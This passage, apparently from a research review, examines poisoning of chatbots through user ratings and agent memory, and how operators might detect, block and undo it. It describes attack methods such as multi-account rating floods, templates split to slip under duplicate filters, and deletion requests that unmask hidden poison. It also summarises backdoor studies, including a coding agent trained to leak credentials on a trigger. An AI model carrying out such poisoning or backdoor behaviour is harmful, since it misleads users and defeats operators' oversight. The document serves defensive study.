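An agent's behaviour can get worse without any attacker. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, found that agents broke safety rules more often as they accumulated harmless memories. An operator that treated every gradual decline as poisoning would investigate many honest users. A decline is a reason to examine the agent's memory, but the memory system itself may be the cause.

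*Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) measures the false-alarm problem for a detector that looks for an agent retrieving something from memory and then sending a message. Within poisoned sessions, the detector separated successful attacks from failed ones with an AUC of 0.99, which means that it would rank a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 99% of the time.

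But agents produced the same sequence when they used memory legitimately before sending a message. An attack requires the assistant to look up an address before sending an email, and users want it to do that too. Across tests of 13 models, the false-positive rate was between 24.7% and 57.6%. Even if the detector caught every attack, an alarm would multiply the odds of an attack by about 4 at the lowest rate and by only about 1.7 at the highest. If the odds started at 1 to 10,000, an alarm would raise them to about 1 to 2,500 at best.

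Some attacks can succeed without leaving even this trace. In many applications, the surrounding software adds memories to the context automatically, so the agent's recorded actions don't include a retrieval step. The trace then appears only if the developer logs retrieval separately.

Having a language model read the whole sequence doesn't remove the problem. *AgentDrift* (Pinjari, 2026) presents 12,536 synthetic sequences of agent actions, with each of their 71,024 steps labelled so that researchers can test whether a detector finds the point where an attack begins. The collection includes 1,500 "hard negatives", harmless cases that are easy to mistake for attacks, and a language model used to check the data did mistake them for attacks.

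Collections like this also contain a far higher share of attacks than an operator would see. About 44% of the sequences in Pinjari's collection are attacks. If a detector caught 99% of attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of everything else, nearly 99% of its alarms on that collection would be correct. If only one sequence in 10,000 were an attack, roughly 1% of its alarms would be correct.

### What it costs to watch for patterns

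False accusations are the most direct harm. Even if an operator's calculations are correct and it acts only when the odds are 50 to 1 that a group is attacking, it will be wrong about one group in 51. If it bans 1,000 groups of 50 accounts each, about 980 innocent people lose their accounts. They will find it hard to defend themselves, because nothing they wrote broke a rule and the accusation rests on their resemblance to other people. The operator may refuse to explain that resemblance in case real attackers learn to avoid it.

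The mistakes would probably fall more often on people who share a network address, buy the same cheap phone or copy prompts because they aren't confident in the language, since they are easier to link to one another than people with their own connections and varied writing. Activists are at particular risk because they often aim to get many people to say the same thing.

Linking accounts also intrudes on privacy in a way that filtering single messages does not. The operator has to compare devices, payments, locations and interests across accounts that people may have kept separate on purpose. Someone might use one account for work and another for questions about an illness. A system that links the two to the same person has created a sensitive record, even if it finds no attack.

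An operator can limit this by linking only the accounts whose data might change the system for others. Users who have turned off training, submit no ratings and have no access to a shared memory can't poison what strangers receive, so the operator doesn't need to compare their chats with anyone else's to prevent poisoning.

Slow attacks also give operators a reason to keep data for longer. Suppose an attacker sends one suspicious message a week. An operator that keeps a year's data could link 50 of them and reach odds of 50 to 1 that the sender is an attacker. Deleting everything after 30 days protects honest users' privacy, but it leaves the operator with at most about four or five of these messages at a time, and with four the odds are about 1 to 3,500.

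Operators can reduce this conflict by keeping a running score for each account and deleting the text. The score takes up little space and reveals much less than the conversations do. But if the operator later discovers that 20 accounts share a payment card, it can't check whether they were promoting the same claim, because the score records only how suspicious each account seemed. Keeping a short label for the subject of each rating would solve that, but it would also create a lasting record of what each person had asked about. A long-lived score is also weaker if the operator keeps redefining ordinary behaviour from recent traffic, because a patient attacker can shift that definition.

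## How can an operator keep poisoned input out of the next update?

An operator that trains in batches can remove poisoned input at several points between a user's click and the release of the updated model. Suppose in one month honest users send 560,000 ratings, and an attacker with four accounts sends 200 thumbs-up ratings for the claim that wags exist. The operator wants to keep as many honest ratings and as few of the attacker's as possible.

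### Recording where each rating came from

The operator first has to store each rating with its account, date, full prompt and answer, and the model version that wrote the answer. It should also record which saved memories and retrieved documents were in the context, because an honest user may give a thumbs up to an answer that a poisoned memory has distorted.

*Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026), a review of web security and language models, calls such records a critical defence but describes preventing poisoning in large training pipelines as an unsolved problem. The records don't remove poisoned input by themselves. They can show which account praised the wag and when, but not whether the animal exists. The other defences still depend on them, because an operator can't limit an account's contribution without knowing which ratings came from it.

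The records also make testing more reliable, because they let an operator put all of a user's ratings in either the training data or the test data. If the operator splits ratings at random, some of an attacker's ratings may end up in each, and a model that has learned the attacker's lie will then score well on the test questions the attacker supplied. WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, stores users' network addresses in scrambled form, so researchers can group one person's conversations without seeing the address. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) used these scrambled addresses to keep each person's conversations together when splitting the data.

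### Holding the batch back

In a data quarantine, the operator stores new ratings for a fixed period before training on them, which gives the security team time to identify hostile accounts. An account may start sending spam, for example, or turn out to share a payment card with a banned one. A team that finds a fifth of the remaining hostile accounts each week will find 59% of the original group in four weeks. The operator can then delete those accounts' ratings before training, which is much easier than removing their influence from the model's weights afterward.

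Shuster and colleagues planned to train BlenderBot 3 in large batches, which would have left time to quarantine new user data before training on it. The two-hour update cycle of Cursor's code-completion model is too short for that.

A quarantine also makes the attacker wait longer to learn whether an attempt has worked. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) draws on experience with Gmail's spam filter and advises operators to give attackers as little feedback as possible and to delay it. But it offers no measurements to support this advice, and a quarantine doesn't stop an account that behaves normally until the period ends.

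### Removing near-duplicates

Next, the operator can group ratings whose prompts are nearly identical and keep only one or a few from each group. If the attacker has used one template 200 times, this removes almost all of the attacker's ratings.

An operator can thin out repeated prompts without deciding why people sent them. Repetition is weak evidence of an attack because honest users also send repeated prompts. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators* started with 837,989 WildChat conversations, and removing exact duplicates took out only 1.4% of them. A search for repeated runs of words then removed 36% of the 474,405 English conversations, mostly formulaic requests that people had copied and pasted.

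A filter that removes repeated messages only above a fixed count can miss poisoned records written from several templates. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) removed conversations from a larger version of WildChat if the same first message opened at least 50 of them, and had a similar rule for shared opening words. A threshold of 50 would miss 200 records split evenly among five templates, because each template would account for only 40. Varying the template doesn't seem to weaken the attack, since Hillel and colleagues found no significant difference between a single wording and a mixture on multiple-choice questions.

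The WildChat researchers also wanted to exclude one very prolific user, so they deleted every conversation that mentioned any of four characters from a video game. This would have removed other fans' conversations too. Limiting how much each account could contribute would have been more precise.

### Capping what one account can contribute

A contribution cap limits how many ratings from one account enter an update. If the cap is $c$, an attacker who wants 200 accepted ratings needs at least $200/c$ accounts.

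The table also includes an invented group of honest users to show how many honest ratings caps would discard. In this group, 90,000 users send two ratings each, 9,000 send 20 each and 1,000 send 200 each, for a total of 560,000 ratings.

| Cap per account | Accounts needed for 200 ratings | Ratings accepted from four hostile accounts | Honest ratings kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 | 200 | 410,000 (73%) |
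| 5 | 40 | 20 | 230,000 (41%) |
| 1 | 200 | 4 | 100,000 (18%) |

A cap of 50 ratings per account raises the poisoning rate here from 0.036% to 0.049%, because the attacker's four accounts send exactly 50 ratings each and lose nothing, while the most active honest users lose most of theirs. A cap of 5 removes 90% of the attacker's ratings but also more than half of the honest ones.

Bursztein recommends either capping each account's influence or reducing the weight of its contributions as it makes more of them. For example, an account's first rating could count fully, its second as a half and its third as a third. Heavy users would still have some influence, but 50 ratings from one account would add up to only about 4.5 full ratings. An attacker would then need 45 accounts, each sending 50 ratings, to match 200 full ratings.

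A cap on ratings per account has to cover all the data in the training set, whenever it arrived. If the operator allows five ratings per account in each update cycle and keeps old data in the training set, four accounts can still contribute 200 ratings over ten cycles.

Attackers can respond by getting more accounts. Bursztein reports that limits of this kind across the industry helped create busy black markets in accounts and network addresses. An operator can apply the cap to linked accounts as a group. If an attacker's 40 accounts share four payment cards and each card's group may contribute five ratings, the operator accepts only 20 ratings from them. Grouping accounts by network address could limit a whole university to five ratings. But people linked by mistake would lose only some influence over training, whereas a ban would take away their accounts.

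### Trusting some users more than others

An operator can give more weight to users whose past ratings have proved reliable. The classic test of this approach is *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, which Da Ju and three colleagues at Meta published in 2022. They trained a small classifier to recognise unsafe messages, using labels from simulated helpers and trolls.

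Ju and colleagues took messages that crowdworkers had already labelled correctly and assigned them to imaginary users, about ten messages each. Each training set had only 200 messages. Half of the users were helpers, who kept the correct labels. The other half were trolls, who changed labels according to a fixed pattern. Ordinary trolls reversed 80% of their labels, "safe trolls" labelled everything safe, and "gaslight trolls" sent only unsafe messages that were hard to recognise and labelled them all safe.

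To find the trolls, the researchers divided the data into parts, trained a model on all but one part, and compared its predictions for that part with the users' labels. They repeated this for each part. One method deleted every label that differed from the model's prediction. Another deleted all of a user's data if too many of their labels differed. A combined method dropped the worst users, then deleted the remaining suspicious labels. The table shows the final classifier's error rate, where guessing would give 50%.

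| Treatment of the data | Helpers only | Ordinary trolls | Safe trolls | Gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 4% | 31% | 21% | 21% |
| Deleting suspicious labels | 5% | 19% | 20% | 31% |
| Deleting suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 20% | 38% |
| Doing both | 5% | 12% | 10% | 28% |
| Removing all troll data perfectly | 4% | 8% | 6% | 5% |

The combined method came fairly close to perfect removal against ordinary trolls. A softer method gave each label a score,

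$$\text{score} = \alpha f + (1-\alpha)\,g$$

where $f$ is the probability that the checking model gives to the user's label, $g$ is the average of $f$ over the same user's other labels, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. Suppose that $f$ is 0.7 for one label but the user's other labels average only 0.2. With $\alpha = 0.5$ the score is 0.45, so an operator that requires 0.5 would drop a label that looks acceptable alone. This method had an error rate of 15% against ordinary trolls, and it did no harm when there were none.

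The result for gaslight trolls is the most worrying one for planted claims, because all three defences in the table did worse against them than no defence. Ju and colleagues suggest that part of the problem was the lack of correctly labelled examples of such messages. The checking model had also learned from the same poisoned batch. Someone who praises a false claim about wags is much like a gaslight troll, because every rating they give endorses something false on a subject that nobody else has rated.

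The researchers also tried the softer method on 527 messages that people had sent to BlenderBot 3. It found bad messages more accurately than judging each message alone, but the test didn't cover dishonest ratings. Xu and colleagues later removed suspect users' ratings from BlenderBot's data, which helped only a little.

More recent work concentrates on careless users. ChatGPT sometimes shows two answers and asks which is better. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose taking the two answers from different models, one stronger than the other. If attentive people prefer the stronger model with probability $\mu$, a user with attentiveness $\eta$ chooses it with probability

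$$\frac{1}{2} + \eta\left(\mu - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

An operator can use an algorithm to estimate each user's attentiveness, η, from their choices between a stronger and a weaker model, then train only on the attentive users. With $\mu = 0.7$, a fully attentive user ($\eta = 1$) picks the stronger model 70% of the time, and a user who clicks at random ($\eta = 0$) picks it half the time. Cai and Li report that this filtering improved the trained models. The estimate needs a fair amount of history from each user, because after 20 choices the share that went to the stronger model still varies by about 11 percentage points by chance.

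Their model limits $\eta$ to values between 0 and 1, so it can't represent a user who deliberately picks the worse answer. It also wouldn't catch an attacker who chooses honestly on every subject except wags, because that attacker would look attentive. No one seems to have tested trust weighting on a current chat model against attackers who first build up a good record.

### Limiting the pull of unusual contributions

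Robust aggregation combines many contributions while limiting the effect of unusual ones. Taking the median is a simple example. If nine people estimate a price at about £10 and a tenth says £1,000, the average is about £109 but the median is still about £10. An operator could work out how each user's ratings would change the model's weights, then take the median of these changes or shrink any that are exceptionally large.

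Shrinking large changes does little against a planted claim, because each thumbs up for the wag has an effect of ordinary size. Taking the median of users' effects can block the attack, but it can also discard correct feedback from a small group. Suppose that 40 hostile accounts among 10,000 each push the wag claim up by 1, and the other 9,960 users have no effect on it. The average push is 0.004 and the median is 0, so the attack fails under the median. But if 40 nurses had corrected the chatbot about a rare disease, the numbers would be the same and the median would discard their correction too. If the operator takes the median only among people who rated the subject, it keeps the nurses' correction, but the attack also succeeds because the median for the wag is now 1.

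Looking for surprising answers can also fail. Weeks and colleagues suggest, as future work, using a clean chatbot to measure how likely each response in the training data is. That could expose sudden abuse, but the attacker described by Hillel and colleagues uses prompts that already make the model give the false answer about half the time, so the answer isn't surprising in context. The operator might do better to give the clean model the plain question, without the attacker's instructions, and measure how likely the false answer is then.

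*Shifting from Injection to Interaction* also recommends differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that no single record has much effect. In the standard definition, adding or removing one record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, and for $k$ records the limit is $e^{k\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, one rating can raise the probability of a false answer by at most about 11%. For 200 ratings, the limit is a factor of about 485 million, which offers no protection. If the same guarantee covers whole accounts, four accounts can raise the probability by at most a factor of 1.5. The noise required for this would also make it harder for the model to learn from honest users.

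### Comparing the old and new models

Any poisoned input the filters miss goes into training, so the operator should check the new model before releasing it. Bursztein recommends running the old and new versions on the same traffic to compare their output, and keeping a fixed set of test cases that every new version must pass. That advice is about spam filters. Between late November 2017 and early 2018, attackers ran at least four large campaigns to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting spam as legitimate mail.

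General benchmarks can easily miss a planted claim, as they did in the experiments by Hillel and colleagues. A test with 1,000 questions on subjects drawn at random from a million has a 0.1% chance of including a particular planted subject.

A better approach is to choose questions from the batch itself. The operator could list the 500 subjects whose ratings rose most since the last update, then ask both models about each one 50 times. If the chance of the false answer about wags has gone from 1% to 10%, the new model will give it about five times in 50 answers, and the old model usually once or not at all. The test takes 50,000 answers. Software can pick out the subjects where the answers have changed, so people need to check only those.

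The questions should take several forms, since the false claims in Hillel and colleagues' study affected multiple-choice answers much more than open-ended ones. Including some of the logged prompts could also expose a backdoor whose trigger the operator doesn't know.

A gradual attack might not produce a burst of ratings or a noticeable change between versions. If the false answer becomes two percentage points more common in each cycle, the increase may look like chance in every comparison with the previous model. Comparing each new version with a model from a year ago, or from before any training on users' data, would show the accumulated change.

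When the chatbot's answers on a subject have changed, the operator can train another copy without the suspicious ratings. If the change disappears, the ratings probably caused it. This takes an extra training run, but it can separate the effects of changes released together. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update, for example, combined several changes.

### Releasing in stages

In a staged rollout, the operator gives the new model to perhaps 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone, and keeps the old version ready. This works well for broad faults if the operator measures the right thing, which OpenAI failed to do in its small trial of its GPT-4o update. OpenAI has since promised to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when such trials look good, and to consider an extra stage in which volunteers try the model early. An attacker could volunteer too, so the operator shouldn't base the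 release decision on the volunteers' ratings alone.

A staged rollout is much less likely to expose a planted claim. Suppose people have ten million conversations a day with the chatbot and one in a million is about wags. During the 1% stage, the new model would get one such conversation every ten days, and the user might believe the answer. The rollout would still limit the harm if somebody found the claim some other way.

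### How well tested are these measures?

An adaptive attacker knows or guesses the defence and changes the attack to get round it. Weeks and colleagues tested toxicity filters against such attackers, but left out defences based on user accounts because these would have complicated the experiment. There is less evidence for the measures in this section.

| Measure | Support | Tested against an adaptive attacker? |
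|---|---|---|
| Records of origin | Recommended in *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* | No |
| Quarantine | General reasoning; Bursztein's advice to delay feedback | No |
| Near-duplicate removal | Routine in cleaning research data | No |
| Contribution caps | Bursztein's recommendation, based on work with Gmail | No published test; attackers buy accounts in response to similar limits |
| Trust weighting | Ju and colleagues' experiments | No, only against fixed patterns, one of which defeated it |
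| Robust aggregation | Theory | Not for planted claims in chatbots |
| Comparison tests | Bursztein's recommendation | No |
| Staged rollout | Used by OpenAI | No |

Using several of these measures together should force an attacker to get more accounts, vary the wording, wait longer and avoid an obvious burst of activity. That is a reasonable argument for doing so, but nobody has measured how well the combination works.

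### The price honest users pay

The defences slow improvement even when nobody is attacking. In Ju and colleagues' experiment, deleting suspicious users raised the error rate from 4% to 6% when every user was a helper. Caps discard ratings from the people who use the chatbot most, and a month-long quarantine delays corrections as well as false information.

People with unusual opinions may lose their influence altogether. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates each rater's reliability by assuming that every comparison has one true preference. That assumption is reasonable for arithmetic but doubtful for matters of taste. In a sample of 5,000 WildChat users, *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* found that 84.5% preferred a serious, formal tone and 4.9% a casual, humorous one. A trust score based on agreement would count the smaller group as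 unreliable because their preferences differ from the majority's.

Even removing people who contradict themselves can change what the model learns. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing preference data, and the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The new verdicts may be better, since the discarded answers may not have reflected real opinions, but an operator that filters users for security is also deciding whose values count. It could reduce this problem by basing trust scores only on questions with checkable answers.

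Human reviewers can correct some of the filters' mistakes, but the work is slow. If the filters flag 2% of the month's 560,000 honest ratings, checking them at three minutes each takes 560 hours, a month's work for more than three full-time people. The reviewers also need to know the subject. Cai and Li note that users are often better judges of answers to their own questions than paid annotators are, which is one reason operators want users' ratings.

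## Does banning the attacker end the attack?

Banning an account stops it from sending anything new, but doesn't change what the operator has already stored or trained on. A rate limit, which caps how many messages an account can send in an hour, slows the arrival of poisoned input but doesn't affect what has already arrived. Fixing a vulnerability blocks one route for poisoned input but doesn't remove what already came through it. For example, if an operator stops web pages from writing to users' memories, the application will still retrieve the notes that hostile pages saved before the fix.

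The operator therefore has to clean up stored memories, ratings and logs awaiting training, and any weights that training has already changed. How hard this is depends mostly on when someone notices the problem.

### Nine weeks of a poisoning attack

In week 1 of this invented timeline, an account gives 200 thumbs-up ratings to the claim that wags exist. The operator bans the account for spamming in week 3 and releases a model trained on the ratings in week 5. In week 9, the operator learns that the chatbot has been describing wags to strangers.

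| Week | Event | What the operator can still undo | Records it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The ratings arrive | The whole attack, by deleting the ratings | The account behind each rating |
| 3 | The operator bans the account | The whole attack, by withdrawing the ratings from the training queue | The same, plus a list of any copies of the queue |
| 5 | The updated model ships | Further false answers, by restoring the old model | The old weights and a list of the ratings in the update |
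| 9 | Someone finds the fault | Further false answers, but not four weeks of past ones | All of these, plus the model version behind each later rating |

Week 3 is the best chance to stop the attack, because someone has just identified the account as hostile and its ratings haven't yet been used in training. An operator could make every ban automatically hold back the account's unused ratings, and release them if the user wins an appeal. This works only if the hold also covers copies. If the training team copied the queue in week 2, holding back the originals in week 3 won't keep the ratings out of the update.

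In week 5 the operator can return to the previous model, as OpenAI did in about a day with GPT-4o. This removes the false claim, but also everything honest users taught the chatbot in the same update.

By week 9 the claim may have spread into newer data. Some users will have asked about wags, believed the answer and given it a thumbs up. Those ratings come from honest accounts, so a search for the banned account won't find them. The operator has to search for ratings of the poisoned model's answers about wags. If the operator has since released another update built on the week-5 weights, that model may have inherited the claim too. Repairing the model also won't undo what people have already said or done because of the claim.

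The survey *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (2024) notes that poisoned data may already have affected a model by the time anyone identifies the attack.

### Finding every copy of a planted memory

A planted note can do harm throughout the nine weeks. Deleting it may not be enough, because the application may already have copied its claim into other notes.

For the operator to trace the notes that a hostile note influenced, the application needs to record each note's source and which older notes the model had in its context when it wrote the new one. The operator can then follow the links forward from the hostile note. Some linked notes will be harmless, because a model can have a note in its context without using it, so somebody has to check them. A log of retrievals would also show which users' answers the hostile note may have affected, and the operator could warn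 those users.

Without such records, the operator can restore the whole memory store from a backup made before the attack. This requires knowing when the attack began, and it also deletes every legitimate note saved since the backup.

### Retraining without the attacker's data

Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld point out in *Hard to Forget* that retraining a model from scratch without a user's data removes that data's influence completely. However, this takes a great deal of computing power. If the poisoned ratings entered in the last update, the operator may only need to go back to the weights from before that update and repeat it without the banned account's ratings. This keeps what honest users contributed to the update, which would be lost if the operator only restored the old weights. If five more updates have followed, each building on the one before, the operator has to repeat those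 too.

Retraining fails if the operator has found only some of the poison. Schoepf and Foster (2024) say in *Potion* that this is the usual difficulty in practice, and that the remaining poison restores the backdoor in the new model. Suppose the attacker in the timeline had sent another 100 ratings from a second account that nobody linked to the first. Repeating the update without the first account's 200 ratings would leave those 100 in place, and they might be enough to bring the claim back.

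In week 9 the operator has a new clue, which is the false answer itself. Influence methods work backwards from such an answer to the training examples that made it more likely. One of them, TracIn, uses copies of the weights saved during training. For a training example $z$ and the false answer $z^*$, it computes

$$I(z, z^*) = \sum_t \eta_t\, \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta_t, z) \cdot \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta_t, z^*)$$

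where $\theta_t$ is the $t$-th saved copy, $\eta_t$ is the learning rate at that point and $\ell$ is the loss. The product is positive when training on $z$ also pushed the model towards $z^*$. The operator can rank all the ratings by this score and inspect those at the top, which might lead to the second account. *Delta-Influence* (2024) also uses influence functions to find and remove poison. The cost is considerable, since TracIn needs a gradient for every rating at every saved copy, and the operator must still have both the ratings and the copies.

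### Does later clean training wash the poison out?

Further training on clean data may not make the false claim fade. The best-known evidence comes from Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They trained models with up to 7 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then turned the models into chatbots with clean fine-tuning followed by DPO, a form of preference tuning that learns from pairs of answers.

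Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect after the clean training. One backdoor made models write gibberish after a trigger, in some cases for every prompt tested, and it survived even when the attacker had poisoned only 0.001% of the tokens. A backdoor meant to make models obey harmful requests did not measurably survive. This may be because the clean training included safety examples that directly opposed it, but nothing about gibberish. Zhang and colleagues suggest another possible reason, that their models had too little general training to learn such a complex behaviour.

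The attack most like the claim about wags had no trigger. The poisoned documents were invented chats in which an assistant always preferred one product to another, or gave the wrong answer to a factual comparison. After the clean training, the models favoured the attacker's side more often than unpoisoned models did. In one example, a model says that Texas is slightly smaller than California. However, the main test only checked which of two prepared answers the model assigned a higher probability, much like the multiple-choice tests of poisoned ratings. The attacker also supplied about 100 million tokens, far more than one user could contribute through ratings.

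Newer results show that clean training can remove most of a backdoor and still leave some of it. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a developer unknowingly starts from a poisoned model. The backdoor made a programming agent send secret credentials to the attacker when the agent read a certain comment in code. The developer first fine-tuned the model on clean examples, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for doing tasks well. The table shows how often the backdoor worked.

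| Model size | Before clean training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion weights | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion weights | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Each figure comes from 100 tests, so a difference of one percentage point is a single test. In another test, with the trigger placed at the earliest possible point, the success rate for the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. Zhan and colleagues don't know why. The failure of reinforcement learning to remove the backdoor is less surprising, because it can only discourage what a model does during training. If the trigger never appears in the clean tasks, the model never leaks the credentials during training, so training never penalises the leak.

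Most of the evidence on the other side comes from Souly and colleagues, whose fine-tuned backdoor almost disappeared after a long run of clean data. They also planted a backdoor in Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, so that a trigger made it switch to German. This backdoor weakened slowly when they continued the model's general training on clean text. In one test, its success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the amount of clean training, so going from 100 to 1,000 steps reduced it about as much as going from 10 to 100. The last traces could therefore take a very long time to fade.

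Backdoors that worked equally well at first faded at different speeds, depending on how the researchers mixed the poison into the data. An operator therefore can't use a backdoor's initial strength to predict how long it will last.

Training aimed at the fault worked much faster. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 German questions with English answers, and the backdoor's success fell almost to zero. In week 9, an operator would probably do better to train on correct answers about wags than to wait for unrelated data to help. But it can do this only for faults it knows about. If the banned account also praised a false claim about a company, training on wags won't correct that claim, which is another reason to trace everything the account sent.

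None of these experiments planted a claim through users' ratings, so they don't show how quickly one would fade.

### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning tries to remove the effect of chosen training data without the cost of full retraining. If $A(D)$ is the model that training produces from the data $D$, and $P$ is the poisoned part, an unlearning method $U$ should achieve

$$U\big(A(D), P\big) \approx A(D \setminus P)$$

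so that the repaired model behaves like one that never saw the poison. One simple method, gradient ascent, runs training backwards on the poisoned examples:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta, P)$$

Ordinary training subtracts this gradient to reduce the loss, so adding it makes the model worse at reproducing the poison. But the usual loss has no upper limit, so too many of these steps can ruin the model. Other methods continue training on the clean data alone, retrain only some layers of the network, or shrink the weights that matter most to the poisoned examples.

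In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods on an image classifier and on GPT-2, a small language model with 355 million weights that they had trained to judge film reviews. The conditions were generous, since each method received every poisoned example and could use up to 10% of the original training's computing power, but none matched retraining across all the attacks.

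Some methods repaired general damage fairly well. When the researchers poisoned 1,250 of the 50,000 training images to make the classifier less accurate, its accuracy fell to 69.6%. Continuing to train on the clean images raised it to 86.7%, compared with 89.2% for retraining without the poison. Gradient ascent left the classifier guessing at random. But continued clean training generally failed against narrower attacks, and none of the methods they tried on GPT-2 removed a backdoor that made it misjudge reviews containing a chosen word. A planted claim about wags is also a narrow attack, so these failures are more relevant to it than the repair of general damage.

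The study also showed that a common check on unlearning can mislead. The usual check asks whether somebody could still tell from the model's behaviour that an example was in its training data. Pawelczyk and colleagues devised a stricter one, adding a small amount of random noise $\xi_z$ to some training examples and keeping a record of it. After unlearning, they computed for each example

$$I_z = \frac{\langle g_z, \xi_z \rangle}{\epsilon\, \lVert g_z \rVert}$$

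where $\epsilon$ is the size of the noise and $g_z$ describes how the model's loss would change if the original input changed slightly. If the model retains nothing of the noise, these scores average about zero. Most methods did well on the usual check, but on this one none of them fully removed the noise from the image classifier. *Position* (2026) uses the study to argue that poison is an especially informative test of unlearning, because a model can stop reproducing an example and still behave as the example taught it to.

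Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations for the failures. Poisoned examples may move the weights further than the same number of ordinary examples, so a small amount of computing isn't enough to move them back. Poisoned examples may also move the weights at right angles to the directions in which clean examples push, so training on clean data barely reverses the change. That fits the idea that honest ratings on other subjects do little to counter a claim about wags. The researchers found support for both explanations, but only in simple linear models, so the explanations may not hold for a chatbot.

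Other tests give mixed results. *MUBox* (2025) found that success on image classifiers varied greatly with the type of attack and its setting. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) had more encouraging results with nine models that summarise text. Poison in 10% of their training data had made them copy sentences instead of rewriting them. The defence identified poisoned examples by their influence on the model, then used gradient ascent to reduce their effect. About 93% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, and it restored about 85% of the models' normal behaviour. But excessive copying shows up in any summary, so it is easier to notice and measure than one false belief. The 93% figure also doesn't show how much poison the defence missed.

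Schoepf and Foster designed their unlearning method for operators who have found only part of the poison, a situation in which retraining fails. Their method lowered accuracy by an average of 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for the earlier method it builds on. How well unlearning works on larger models is also uncertain, since *SoK* (2025), a review of unlearning for language models, found that most studies use models with only 7 or 8 billion weights.

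On this evidence, an operator that can restore earlier weights and repeat the update should prefer that to unlearning. If it no longer has those weights, it could try unlearning, but it should then test the model by asking about wags in many different ways.

### Deleting personal data and keeping evidence

Each remedy depends on old data, but laws such as the European Union's GDPR give people a right to have their data erased, and many operators delete records on a schedule. An operator that deletes records after 30 days would lose the ratings from week 1 around the time the update ships in week 5. In week 9 the model would still have what it learned from those ratings, but nobody could find out which account had sent them.

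An attacker could have their ratings erased sooner by requesting deletion. This ends the attack if the request arrives before anyone has copied the training data, but a deletion after training removes the evidence without changing the model.

The remedies differ in how much data they require. Returning to an earlier model requires the old weights and a short record of which accounts contributed to which update, with scrambled account names and no text. Unlearning usually requires the poisoned examples. Repeating an update without the poisoned examples requires everyone else's ratings from that update, so it intrudes most on honest users.

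A reasonable compromise is to count the retention period from the model's release instead of from the day a rating arrives. The operator could keep each update's data under restricted access for, say, three months after release, then delete the text and keep only the short record. That would cover a fault found in week 9 but not one found a year later. The operator would also have to tell users that their ratings may be kept past an ordinary deletion deadline, which the law may not always allow.

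Keeping old models as backups raises the same difficulty. Marchant and colleagues note that strict readings of the right to erasure cover models trained on a person's data. On such a reading, an operator that keeps an old model may be preserving the influence of people who have since asked it to delete all their data.

Deletion can also be part of an attack. *Hard to Forget* shows that a user can submit data chosen to make unlearning slow, then ask for its removal, forcing the operator to do a large amount of computation. Di, Douglas and colleagues (2023) describe an attacker who adds poisoned examples along with others that hide their effect, so the model seems normal. The attacker then asks the operator to delete the examples that hide the poison, and the poison takes effect when the model is retrained without them.

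Di and colleagues studied classifiers, but a similar attack might work with ratings. One account could praise the claim about wags while another rejected it, and their ratings might roughly cancel out until the second user asked for their data to be deleted. An operator that retrains to honour such a request should test the new model as thoroughly as any other, even though it has only removed data.
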